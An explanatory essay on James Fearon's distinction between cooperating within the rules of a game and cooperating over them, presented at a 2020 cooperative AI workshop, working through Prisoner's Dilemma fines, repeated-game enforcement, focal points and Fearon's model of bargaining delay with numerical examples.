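# Cooperation within the rules and over the rules: James Fearon's distinction, its models and its use for AI

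## What is the difference between cooperating within the rules and cooperating over them?

On 12 December 2020 the political scientist James Fearon gave a half-hour talk, *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges: Game Play and Game Design*, at a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference. Fearon, a professor at Stanford University, works mainly on war. *Fearon argues for strong military capability in Taiwan, strategic ambiguity* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that he studies war through models of bargaining, in which states have a reason to look for a settlement that both prefer to fighting because wars are costly. His talk divided cooperation in general into two kinds. People can look for a good joint outcome in the situation they are in, or they can work on the situation itself so that good joint outcomes become easier to reach.

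The organisers wanted AI researchers to treat cooperation as a subject of its own. Their announcement, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), defined problems of cooperation as those in which agents look for ways to improve their welfare jointly, with examples ranging from driving on a highway to disarmament. Much of what they asked for concerned the skills of individual agents, such as understanding others and communicating with them, but they also mentioned devising institutions. Both of Fearon's kinds of cooperation were therefore on the agenda before he spoke.

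In his abstract, Fearon distinguishes two problems. The first is how to reach a collectively good outcome "given some set of preferences and structural constraints". The second is how to "design, shape, or shove" those constraints and preferences so that agents make choices with better collective results. In the terms of economic theory, he says, the first is equilibrium selection in a given game, and the second is mechanism design by a "social planner". He adds that political philosophers have long made the same distinction, for instance in arguments about the state of nature. He finds it fairly clear how AI could help with the first problem but less clear how it could help with the second, and he ends by asking whether there could be an AI of constitutional design.

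Those six sentences are most of what remains of the talk. Fearon also took questions for fifteen minutes in a session moderated by Natasha Jaques of Google, but only its title remains, *Cooperation Inside and Over the Rules of the Game*. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2020), speakers recorded their talks in advance, and another talk from the same workshop, Isaac's *Can Cooperation make AI (and Society) Fairer?* (2020), still has a recording page. No recording, slides or transcript of Fearon's talk has turned up. Fearon names no particular game or model in the abstract, so more exact detail has to come from his published articles and the literature around them.

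Cooperation within the rules means reaching a jointly better outcome while the game's actions, information and payoffs stay fixed. Cooperation over the rules means jointly changing any of these so that better outcomes follow. Both terms come from the title of the question session.

### Games, equilibria and planners

In game theory, a game is a description of who acts, what each player can do and know, and what each gets (the payoff) from every combination of choices. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Players who reach an equilibrium therefore stay there, though the outcome can be bad for all of them.

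The Stag Hunt shows why this matters. In Oye's version (*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, 1985), hunters have surrounded a stag. If they all stay in place, they all eat well. If one runs off after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, the runner eats lightly and the others eat nothing. If everyone chases rabbits, each has some chance of a light meal. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, because a hunter who leaves swaps a large meal for a small one. Everyone chasing rabbits is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who waited alone for the stag would go hungry.

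Moving the group from rabbits to the stag would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. In this case every hunter would gain, and the rules of hunting could stay as they are. The hunters only need good reason to believe that the others will hunt the stag too. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium the players reach when a game has several. The Stag Hunt is about the easiest case, since all the players agree on which equilibrium is best.

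Mechanism design instead starts with the choice of rules. The designer picks them so that self-interested play produces a desired outcome. Suppose a seller wants a painting to go to whoever values it most but does not know who that is. She can announce that the highest sealed bid wins and that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders who know what the painting is worth to them then have no reason to bid less than that, because their own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. The seller thus learns who values the painting most without relying on the bidders' honesty or generosity.

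Fearon's second kind of problem is a little wider than this textbook account. The seller takes the bidders' preferences as given and designs the rules around them, but Fearon includes preferences among the things that a designer may "shape, or shove". For example, a fine changes what littering costs, while a campaign that makes people ashamed of littering changes what they want. Both change the payoffs, so both count as changing the game, though economists would normally call only the fine "mechanism design".

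### A fine for defecting

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game in which sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off. In Oye's telling, the police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate one. Keeping quiet is cooperating with the other prisoner, and talking is defecting.

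New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where higher is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives their usual names: 5 is the temptation to defect alone, 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, 1 the punishment for mutual defection and 0 the sucker's payoff. Each cell below lists Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
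|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She does better by defecting whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. So when the game is played once, its only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each gets 1 although both could have had 3. Trust would not solve this problem as it does for the hunters, because Ann would gain 2 by defecting even if she were certain that Ben would cooperate.

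One way out is to repeat the game. If the two players expect to keep meeting, each can cooperate as long as the other does and defect forever after the first betrayal. A player who defects then gains 2 in that round but loses 2 in every later one, because the payoff falls from 3 to 1. Defecting therefore doesn't benefit players who care enough about later rounds. But permanent defection is still an equilibrium, since Ann has no reason to cooperate if she expects Ben to defect forever. Repetition adds good equilibria to a game that had only a bad one, and the players now face Fearon's first problem, which is getting to a good one.

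The other way is to change the payoffs. Suppose Ann and Ben agree beforehand that anyone who defects pays a fine of *f*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − *f*, and defecting against a defector brings 1 − *f*. Cooperation is the better choice against a cooperator if 3 > 5 − *f*, that is, if *f* > 2. Against a defector it is better if 0 > 1 − *f*, that is, if *f* > 1. Any fine above 2 meets both conditions, and then each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. With a fine of 3 the game looks like this:

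| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann defects** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Both players cooperate and get 3 each, and nobody ever pays the fine. This works even if the players are impatient and meet only once. Each has a reason to vote for the fine in advance, because it raises their payoff from 1 to 3.

The effect of the fine depends on its size. A fine below 1 only makes both players poorer, since they still defect and pay it. A fine between 1 and 2 makes each player want to do the opposite of what the other does. With a fine of 1.5, for example, defecting against a cooperator brings 3.5, which is better than the 3 from cooperating, while defecting against a defector brings −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from cooperating. This is the payoff ordering of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will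 swerve. It has two equilibria in which one player defects and the other cooperates. Ann and Ben disagree about which is better, so changing the rules has given them a new and worse problem of equilibrium selection.

Changing the payoffs can also create a common interest where the original game has none. Oye sets aside situations he calls Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, because policy coordination cannot then make both sides better off. That is right if the payoffs are fixed. But suppose mutual defection gives Ann 2 and Ben 1, while mutual cooperation would give Ann 1 and Ben 4. Ann will refuse to cooperate. If Ben can commit to paying her 2 for cooperating, she ends up with 3 and he with 2, so both do better than under mutual defection.

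All of this assumes that someone collects the fine. Suppose Ann has defected while Ben cooperated, and she holds her 5. She keeps 2 if she pays the fine of 3 and all 5 if she refuses. The second table leaves out the option to refuse, and the original dilemma returns once it is included. Making the fine payable to Ben does not help. The threshold stays at 2, but Ben can no more force Ann to pay him 3 than he could force her to cooperate.

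A deposit would work better. Each player hands over 3 before the game starts and gets it back only after cooperating, so a defector cannot refuse to pay. But someone then has to hold the deposits and judge who defected, and that person would be tempted to keep the 6 units. Ann and Ben could instead rely on repeated play, with Ben ending all cooperation if Ann refuses to pay the fine. Refusing would then save her 3 once but lose her 2 in every later round, so she would pay if she were patient. This can work, and it has the advantage that a lapse no longer has to end the relationship. But the new rule then depends on repeated play, which could have supported cooperation without any fine.

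### The state of nature and the missing planner

Political philosophers have long asked who collects the fine, which is why Fearon can point to arguments about the state of nature. In such an argument, a philosopher imagines people living without government, works out how they would treat one another and uses the result to explain what government is for. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known version in 1651. Where people have no security beyond their own strength, he writes, there is no industry, "because the fruit thereof is uncertain", and no farming or shipping. There is continual fear of violent death, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". People need not be wicked to end up this way, since someone who would happily leave his neighbours alone still has a reason to strike first if he cannot rely on them to leave him alone. Hobbes's remedy is to change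 the game. People covenant with one another to set up a sovereign who collects the fine, and the sovereign's power to punish makes it safe to keep promises.

Whether Hobbes's people need a sovereign depends on which game life without government resembles. Well-founded trust would be enough in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, trust would not help, and only a change in the payoffs would.

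Hobbes also saw that his remedy works only within a state. Kings, he writes in the same chapter of *Leviathan*, have always stood toward each other "in the state and posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another. He thought this less ruinous than war between individuals, since an armed king at least protects the work of his subjects, and he did not propose a sovereign over the kings.

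Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of an authority above states that can enforce agreements, not chaos. Oye stresses that states under anarchy sometimes fight and sometimes achieve tariff truces and arms control. But they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, because no state can hand ultimate control over its conduct to someone else.

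The economists' translation of Fearon's second problem fits worst here, because mechanism design assumes a planner outside the game who announces the rules and can hold the players to them. The seller of the painting is in that position because she owns it and courts enforce the sale. No one is in that position among states, yet states do change the games they play. In 1985, thirty-five years before Fearon's talk, Oye asked what "higher order strategies" governments can use to alter the circumstances they face. In his account, states themselves work on the payoffs, the prospect of meeting again and the number of players who have to agree.

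Fearon's earlier work has no planner either. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), states bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, then enforce the chosen one by threatening to retaliate. Every proposal comes from a state that will have to live under the result and prefers terms that suit it. The governments that write a penalty into a treaty may later owe it themselves, and no one else is there to collect it.

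## How do rivals cooperate when nobody can change the rules?

Suppose two rival states each have spy satellites and each could shoot down the other's. No court would punish the state that fired first, but both may hold fire because each expects to lose its own satellites if it attacks. Fearon uses this example to sum up the cooperation theory of the 1980s, which tried to explain how states can keep to useful arrangements with no government above them. Its main contributors were the political scientists Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane, Kenneth Oye, Arthur Stein and Duncan Snidal.

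They had a practical reason to ask. The United States had overseen the building of the postwar economic order, but Keohane judged in *After Hegemony* that it had become less dominant and less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. If the order had depended on American leadership, it would now need another source of support. There was also a dispute about theory. Realists, the dominant school, expected little lasting cooperation under anarchy. According to Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), Stein and Keohane accepted the realist view that states are self-interested, but thought that international regimes, the rules and institutions for handling an issue such as trade, could matter where states acting alone miss outcomes they would all prefer.

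### Permanent retaliation

Ann and Ben's Prisoner's Dilemma shows how patient rivals have to be to cooperate. They now play it repeatedly, with no known last round, for the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both again use the grim trigger strategy, defecting forever after the other's first defection.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If δ is 0.9, a unit next round is worth 0.9 now and a unit the round after is worth 0.81. A low δ can mean that a player is impatient or that the relationship may soon end. Cooperation theorists call the weight of later payoffs the "shadow of the future", which is long when δ is close to 1.

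If both keep cooperating, Ann's payoffs are worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is the temptation minus the reward, divided by the temptation minus the punishment, here (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). Waiting to defect later does not help Ann, since she would face the same choice then. The threat is believable because permanent defection is an equilibrium.

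All this works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If Ann and Ben know that round ten is the last, neither can punish the other for defecting in it, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in round nine, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thinks this matters little for international relations, because governments do not generally know when they will deal with each other for the last time. Stein (1990) disagrees in *Why Nations Cooperate*. He argues that states must treat international politics as a finite game because they can disappear, and that the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation leads them to defect unless they have an agreement.

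The first half of Stein's objection is too strong. A chance that the other state will disappear lowers δ, but only a known end makes cooperation unravel. Fear of exploitation is a more serious problem, because a successful surprise attack can leave the victim unable to retaliate. Oye himself says that a surprise attack resembles a game played once when offence has the advantage, while annual military budget decisions are closer to a repeated game.

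### Late detection and false accusations

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that Ben discovers a defection at once and responds in the next round. If a detection lag means he responds only after *k* rounds, Ann collects 5 in each of those rounds before her payoff drops to 1. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.71 with a lag of two rounds, 0.84 with four and 0.93 with ten. Players who could easily cooperate if they saw defections at once may be unable to do so when cheating stays hidden for long.

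False accusations also raise the threshold for cooperation, but in a different way. Suppose Ben detects real defections immediately, but each cooperative round also has a probability *e* of being followed by a false alarm that sets off permanent retaliation. For Ann, this is much like a chance that the relationship will end anyway, so cooperating does less to preserve it. The condition for cooperation is δ(1 − *e*) ≥ 0.5. If *e* is 10 per cent, the threshold for δ rises only to 0.56.

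The larger loss falls on players who do cooperate. At a δ of 0.9, unbroken cooperation is worth 30 to each player and permanent defection is worth 10. A 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round reduces the value of cooperation to about 20.5, so each player loses nearly half of the gain from cooperating.

Checking accusations reduces false alarms but takes time. If one extra round of checking removed every false alarm, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. Players with a δ of 0.9 should still take the extra round, but players with a δ of 0.6 should not, because the delay would make cheating profitable.

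States often disagree about what counts as a defection. Oye points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what would break the terms of détente, the easing of their rivalry in the 1970s. The European Community and the United States also disagreed about which domestic policies were hidden export subsidies. Even a government that recognises a defection or an act of restraint may be unable to respond. For example, arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even when cancelling it would reciprocate a rival's restraint. Inspections could help states detect defections, but they change what the players know, so agreeing to them is cooperation over the rules.

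### Tit-for-Tat

Permanent retaliation is a harsh response to a single defection. Tit-for-Tat is milder. A player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Oye credits Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) with showing that Tit-for-Tat does better than alternative strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when players can reliably recognise defection and respond in kind.

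Tit-for-Tat is a weaker deterrent than permanent retaliation because its punishment is milder. Ben can defect once for 5, accept 0 in the next round while Ann retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds he gets 5 instead of 3 + 3δ, so he gains by defecting unless δ is at least 2/3. If δ is 0.6, permanent retaliation would keep him cooperating, but Tit-for-Tat would not.

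Tit-for-Tat does better than permanent retaliation after a mistake. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Ben has defected. She defects in the next round, he copies her in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round. That is less than the 3 they would get by cooperating, but much more than the 1 they would get under permanent retaliation. Either can restore cooperation by cooperating once after the other defects.

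But this creates a credibility problem. Suppose Ben really has defected once and both would follow Tit-for-Tat from then on. If Ann retaliates, she starts a cycle of alternating defections worth 5/(1 − δ²) to her, while forgiving him restores cooperation worth 3/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, these are about 26 and 30. Ann prefers to forgive whenever δ is above 2/3, and if Ben knows this, he has less reason to fear retaliation.

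A limited punishment can avoid the problem. Ann and Ben could answer any defection with two rounds in which both defect, and then start cooperating again. A defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the threat works if δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ is at least about 0.62. The threat is credible because defecting is each player's best reply while the other defects. A false alarm leads to only two rounds of mutual defection, rather than a permanent end to cooperation.

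### Payoffs, the future and the number of players

Oye's 1985 essay introduces a volume that he organises around three conditions for cooperation: the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players.

Payoffs affect how much patience cooperation needs. If mutual cooperation brought Ann and Ben 4 each instead of 3, the threshold for permanent retaliation would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But payoffs are hard to observe from outside, and two states that appear to cooperate may have no reason to cheat, which Oye calls Harmony. A convinced free trader keeps his markets open whatever other countries do, so we can't learn from his openness whether retaliation works. Oye also cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken are often the wrong models for international situations. A conflict may instead be a Deadlock, in which case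 there is no failed cooperation to explain.

A longer shadow of the future encourages cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Oye cites laboratory experiments in which repetition raised cooperation substantially. But the experimenters could set the payoffs and decide when play ended, which nobody can do for governments. Oye describes the six case studies in his volume as only a "limited trial" of his hypotheses. Repetition can also make cooperation harder. In Chicken, a driver who expects to meet the same opponent again may refuse to swerve now to gain a reputation for never swerving.

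Cooperation is harder with more players. They have more interests to reconcile and more behaviour to watch, and it is more likely that at least one of them cares little about the future. False accusations also become more frequent. Suppose each player has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly accused in any round, and one accusation ends cooperation for everyone. Cooperation would then last about fifty rounds on average with two players, but only five or six with twenty.

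With more players, retaliation also becomes harder to aim at the defector alone. Oye imagines twenty prisoners instead of two, any one of whom can convict them all by confessing. If the others respond to one confession by confessing too, they punish everyone who stayed loyal. He sees the same difficulty in the alliances of 1914, when retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all.

These conditions help explain why some rivals cooperate and others don't. Governments can also try to change the conditions, as Axelrod and Keohane discuss in the volume's concluding essay.

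### The folk theorem

Players who are patient enough to cooperate still have to settle on a way of doing so, and the folk theorem shows that there can be many. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a simple version. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the game played once, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome in every round by threatening to play the equilibrium forever after if anyone deviates.

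Broader versions cover almost any pattern of play in which each player averages more than the others could force on them. In Ann and Ben's game that minimum is 1, because either player can get at least 1 per round by always defecting. Suppose they both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Ann defects and Ben cooperates. Ann then averages 4 and Ben 1.5. Ben dislikes this arrangement, but he will go along with it if any departure leads to permanent defection and δ is at least about 0.85. The same arrangement with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, as are steady cooperation at 3 each and permanent defection at 1 each.

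The folk theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but not that they will or on what terms. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* argues that neither infinite repetition nor an uncertain end date satisfactorily solves the problem that cooperation unravels in finite games, and it links this conclusion to the folk theorem. If almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, a long shadow of the future is weak grounds for predicting cooperation.

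### Fear and disagreement

Players can fail to reach a good equilibrium because they are unsure what the others will do or because they disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the Stag Hunt the trouble is uncertainty. Here is a version with numbers that fit Oye's story:

| | Ben hunts the stag | Ben chases rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann chases rabbits** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

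Both like the stag best. But if Ann thinks that Ben will stay with probability *p*, hunting the stag is worth 4*p* to her and chasing rabbits is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so she should stay only if *p* is at least 2/3. In a group of ten, where a single deserter lets the stag escape, Ann depends on nine others. If each of them is 95 per cent likely to stay, independently, the chance that all nine stay is 63 per cent. That is below 2/3, so she should go after rabbits.

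States in this position may know one another's preferences and still fail to reach the outcome they all prefer. Stein thinks this knowledge is enough and that they need no regime, but Ann may know that Ben prefers the stag and still worry that he doubts her. A promise doesn't quite settle the matter, because with these payoffs Ann does better chasing rabbits if Ben stays with the stag than if he competes for the rabbits. She would therefore like him to believe her promise even if she meant to break it. Stein does allow that some states want formal assurance. Some will extradite criminals on an informal understanding that other states will do the same, while others insist on a treaty.

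In the Battle of the Sexes the trouble is disagreement. A couple want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the opera and Ben the boxing:

| | Ben goes to the opera | Ben goes to the boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes to the opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann goes to the boxing** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The danger is that Ann holds out for the opera and Ben for the boxing, and they spend the evening apart. Neither has to fear betrayal, because if Ann knows that Ben will be at the boxing, she does best to join him. Talking can also be a way to compete. If Ann announces that she is already at the opera and turns off her phone, Ben's best reply is to go there. States choosing between rival telecommunications standards can face much the same problem, since all gain from a common standard but each would like it to be its own.

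### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling offered one answer to the problem of equilibrium selection. People can often coordinate without talking if one option, called a focal point, stands out to all of them. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock because each expects the other to go there. The clock need not be the best place to meet, and nothing about the payoffs singles it out.

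The solution therefore lies partly outside the mathematics. Oye cites Schelling's remark that the equilibria found by game theorists may help mathematicians to coordinate but will have little influence on world politics unless people can also reach them by "alternative less sophisticated routes". Precedent, a round number or a river on a map can provide such a route. If people keep using the same one, it can become a convention, which Young (1996) defines in *The Economics of Convention* as a pattern of behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing.

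Focal points work best when the players don't much mind which option they choose. When they do mind, each may settle on a different focal point. Suppose Ann has 100 missiles and Ben has 60, and they want to reduce the total to 80. Equal ceilings would leave each with 40. Equal cuts of 40 would leave Ann with 60 and Ben with 20, and halving both forces would leave 50 and 30. All three proposals sound fair and are easy to state. Ben will favour equal ceilings and Ann will favour equal cuts, so looking for a simple rule won't be enough to bring them to agreement.

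### Coordination and collaboration

Stein built a theory of international regimes on the difference between avoiding cheating and settling on an equilibrium. In what he calls a dilemma of common interests, states acting independently end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could reach. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case. States escape such a dilemma through collaboration, which requires clear definitions of cheating and ways to detect it. Stein's examples include the arms control agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the coffee market and had extensive enforcement provisions.

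In a dilemma of common aversions, states mainly want to avoid a particular outcome, and they only need to coordinate on one of several stable ways to avoid it. Drivers, for example, want to avoid collisions, and once everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. Crossroads are harder because each driver would like to go first. Stein compares a rule that Volkswagens always give way to Cadillacs with a rule that every driver gives way to the car on the right. Both prevent collisions, but the same drivers always wait under the first rule, while everyone sometimes goes first under the second.

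Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, similarly argued that scholars had wrongly treated the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He compared it with coordination games, varying the number of strategies, rounds and players and the distribution of power, and concluded that the two kinds of problem affect the stability and adaptability of regimes differently. Fearon notes that Snidal also saw that states might care more about which outcome they coordinate on when they expect to interact for a long time, but expected the stability of coordination usually to outweigh this.

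The folk theorem implies that a collaboration problem also contains a coordination problem, because the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many equilibria that the players rank differently. An arms treaty, for example, needs safeguards against cheating, but it also has to set arms limits, and the two sides want different ones. Fearon therefore objects to treating coordination and collaboration as alternatives, since states generally have to bargain over the terms of a deal before they can enforce it.

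## Why does agreeing on terms take so long when everyone would gain?

Fearon's 1998 article combines bargaining and enforcement in one model. Two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, until one gives in. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the payoffs from cooperating, so choosing a deal could count as either play within the rules or a change to them. Fearon's main result is that patience makes agreements easier to keep, as the cooperation theorists thought, but can also make them slower to reach.

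### Two deals

Let Ann and Ben be the two states. A deal is a number *z* between 0 and 1. If both keep it, Ann gets *z* a year and Ben gets 1 − *z*, so Ann prefers a higher *z* and Ben a lower one. Fearon suggests thinking of *z* as how far Ben opens his market to Ann's products. Only two deals are available, *x* and *y*, with *x* higher than *y*. For example, *y* could be a trade agreement and *x* the same agreement with one more concession from Ben.

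As long as they have no agreement, Ann loses c₁ a year and Ben loses c₂. Fearon treats the state with the lower cost as the more powerful one on that issue, since it has less to lose from going without a deal. Once they agree, their yearly payoffs are these, with Ann's first:

| | Ben keeps the deal | Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps the deal** | *z*, 1 − *z* | −*b*, *a* |
| **Ann cheats** | *a*, −*b* | −c₁, −c₂ |

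A state that cheats a complying partner gets *a*, which is more than 1 and so more than any deal offers. The partner loses *b*, which is larger than *a*. But the cheater gets *a* only during the detection lag of Δ years, because both states use the grim trigger strategy.

Time is continuous in this model, so a discount rate, *r*, replaces δ. A payoff *t* years away is worth e^(−rt) times its face value, where e is the base of natural logarithms. If *r* is 0.1, the equivalent yearly δ is about 0.9, and an income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/*r*, or 10. The shadow of the future is long when *r* is close to zero.

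### Which deals will last

Keeping the deal forever is worth *z*/*r* to Ann. If she cheats, she gets *a* for Δ years and then loses c₁ in every later year, which is worth

(1/r)[a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c₁e^(−rΔ)].

She does at least as well by complying if z ≥ a − (a + c₁)e^(−rΔ), and solving this for rΔ gives rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)]. Ben's calculation is the same, with c₂ for c₁ and 1 − *z* for *z*. A deal lasts only if both want to comply, so the full condition is

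rΔ ≤ min{ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c₂)/(a − 1 + z)]}.

Patience and quick detection make the left side smaller, and a bigger temptation to cheat makes the right side smaller. Suppose cheating brings 20 a year, and going without a deal costs each state 5. Under Ann's ideal deal, *z* = 1, Ben gets 0 a year. He still prefers that to losing 5, but he is more tempted to cheat than Ann is, and his limit is ln(25/20), or about 0.22. If *r* is 0.1, the deal holds if cheating comes to light within 2.2 years. An even split would hold with a lag of up to about 2.5 years. If *r* is 0.05, both times double.

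Power affects which deals are enforceable. If Ben's cost of going without a deal falls to 1 while Ann's stays at 5, and *r* is 0.1, Ann's ideal deal is enforceable only with a lag of up to about six months, while Ben's is enforceable with a lag of a year. With a lag of nine months, only Ben's ideal deal is enforceable, and in any efficient equilibrium Ann accepts it at once. If neither deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain seriously.

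### Waiting for the other side to give in

When both deals are enforceable, the states can fight over the difference between the better and the worse deal, which is *x* − *y* a year, worth (*x* − *y*)/*r* over the whole future. Fearon treats this fight as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side takes losses while waiting for the other to concede.

Some equilibria of this contest involve no delay. If Ann is sure that Ben will never concede, she does best to concede immediately, and Ben then has no reason to concede. In the equilibria with delay, each concedes at a random time, with probabilities that keep the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer.

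That indifference determines how fast each side concedes. Waiting costs Ann *y* + c₁ a year, because she goes without the worse deal and also bears the cost of having no agreement. What she gains by waiting is Ben's yearly rate of conceding times the prize. For the two to balance, Ben must concede at the rate r(y + c₁)/(x − y). By the same reasoning, Ann must concede at the rate r(1 − x + c₂)/(x − y). The contest ends when either gives in, so the two rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum:

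(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and *r* is 0.1. Compared with no agreement, the better deal is worth 6 a year and the worse one 5, so winning is 20 per cent better than losing. Each state concedes at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the average wait for agreement is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. These figures are for the most inefficient equilibrium. In others, one side has some chance of conceding at the start, so the average wait is shorter.

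Halving *r* to 0.05 raises the value of the prize from 10 to 20, but a year of waiting still costs 5, so each state will hold out for a smaller chance of winning it. The average wait doubles to two years, and the chance of agreement within a year falls to 39 per cent. The same change in *r* also doubled the detection lag that the deals can survive, so patience makes the states better at keeping an agreement but slower to reach one.

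In Fearon's example, the states lose about 9 per cent of the present value of agreeing at either discount rate. Patient states wait longer, but they mind a year's delay less. In both cases the expected joint loss equals the value of the prize. But the longer wait is a bigger loss for people who have to live through an arms race or a trade war, because it lasts two years instead of one.

The wait also depends on how far apart the two deals are. If they were 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, the average wait at the original discount rate would fall from a year to just under six months. Fearon extends the argument to cooperation that will end on its own. Central banks may need to act together for only a few months to prop up a currency, so a bank that spends those months holding out for better terms has little left to gain. A trade regime may govern relations for decades, so better terms are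 worth a longer delay.

The model implies that the more powerful state is likely to lose once the waiting has begun, which is hard to believe. Suppose again that Ben's cost of having no agreement is 1 and Ann's is 5. Ben, the more powerful state, then has to concede at five times Ann's rate to keep her indifferent between waiting and conceding, so he is likely to give in first.

### When neither side knows the other's costs

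Fearon's second version gives each state private information, and this puts power back where one would expect it. The deals are again 1 and 0. Each state's cost of having no agreement is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, and each knows only its own. In equilibrium a state with cost *c* holds out for

(1/r) ln[c/(2(c − 1))]

years. If *r* is 0.1, a state with a cost of 2 gives in at once, one with a cost of 1.5 waits about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 waits seventeen. The state with the lower cost always wins. It could simply announce that it is the stronger, but so could a state that was bluffing. Bearing the costs of delay is what makes the claim credible.

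Fearon puts the expected time to agreement at [(ln 8) − 1]/*r*, or roughly 1/*r*. This looks too high, because it averages the later of the two quitting times, while agreement comes at the earlier one. The average of the earlier time over all possible costs is (1 − ln 2)/*r*, or about 0.31/*r*. At a discount rate of 0.1, the states would then take about three years to agree rather than eleven. His main conclusion still holds, because the delay doubles when *r* halves under either formula.

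Three years is also close to the average wait in the first version, which is 3.3 years if both costs are 1.5 and both states know it. In this example, private information has little effect on how long the contest lasts, but it determines who wins.

### Why not split the difference?

States can usually propose something between *x* and *y*, and in some models this ends the delay. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie and know everything about each other's preferences. Suppose a pie divided one round later is worth 90 per cent as much. If Ann proposes first, she offers Ben about 47 per cent. If Ben refused, he could propose next and keep about 53 per cent, but that share a round later is worth only about 47 per cent of the pie now, so he accepts. The players agree at once however patient they are, and more patient players split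 the pie more evenly.

This result depends on full information. The Coase conjecture extends it to some cases with private information. A seller who does not know what a buyer would pay might start with a high price and lower it step by step. But if she can quickly lower it again, the buyer will wait, so she may as well start low. Trade happens sooner as the two sides lose less by waiting, which is the reverse of what happens in Fearon's model.

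Fearon accepts that bargaining theory does not clearly settle the question, but he replies that the Coase conjecture holds only under fairly restrictive conditions: one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal is possible. When both sides make offers, some equilibria involve long delays. A state that loses little by waiting rejects a compromise to show that it can hold out, and the less harm delay does, the longer it has to wait to prove this. Fearon takes his strongest support from Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, who in 1994 studied players unsure of each other's bargaining strategies. They found that nearly every such game turns into a war of attrition as the time between offers shrinks.

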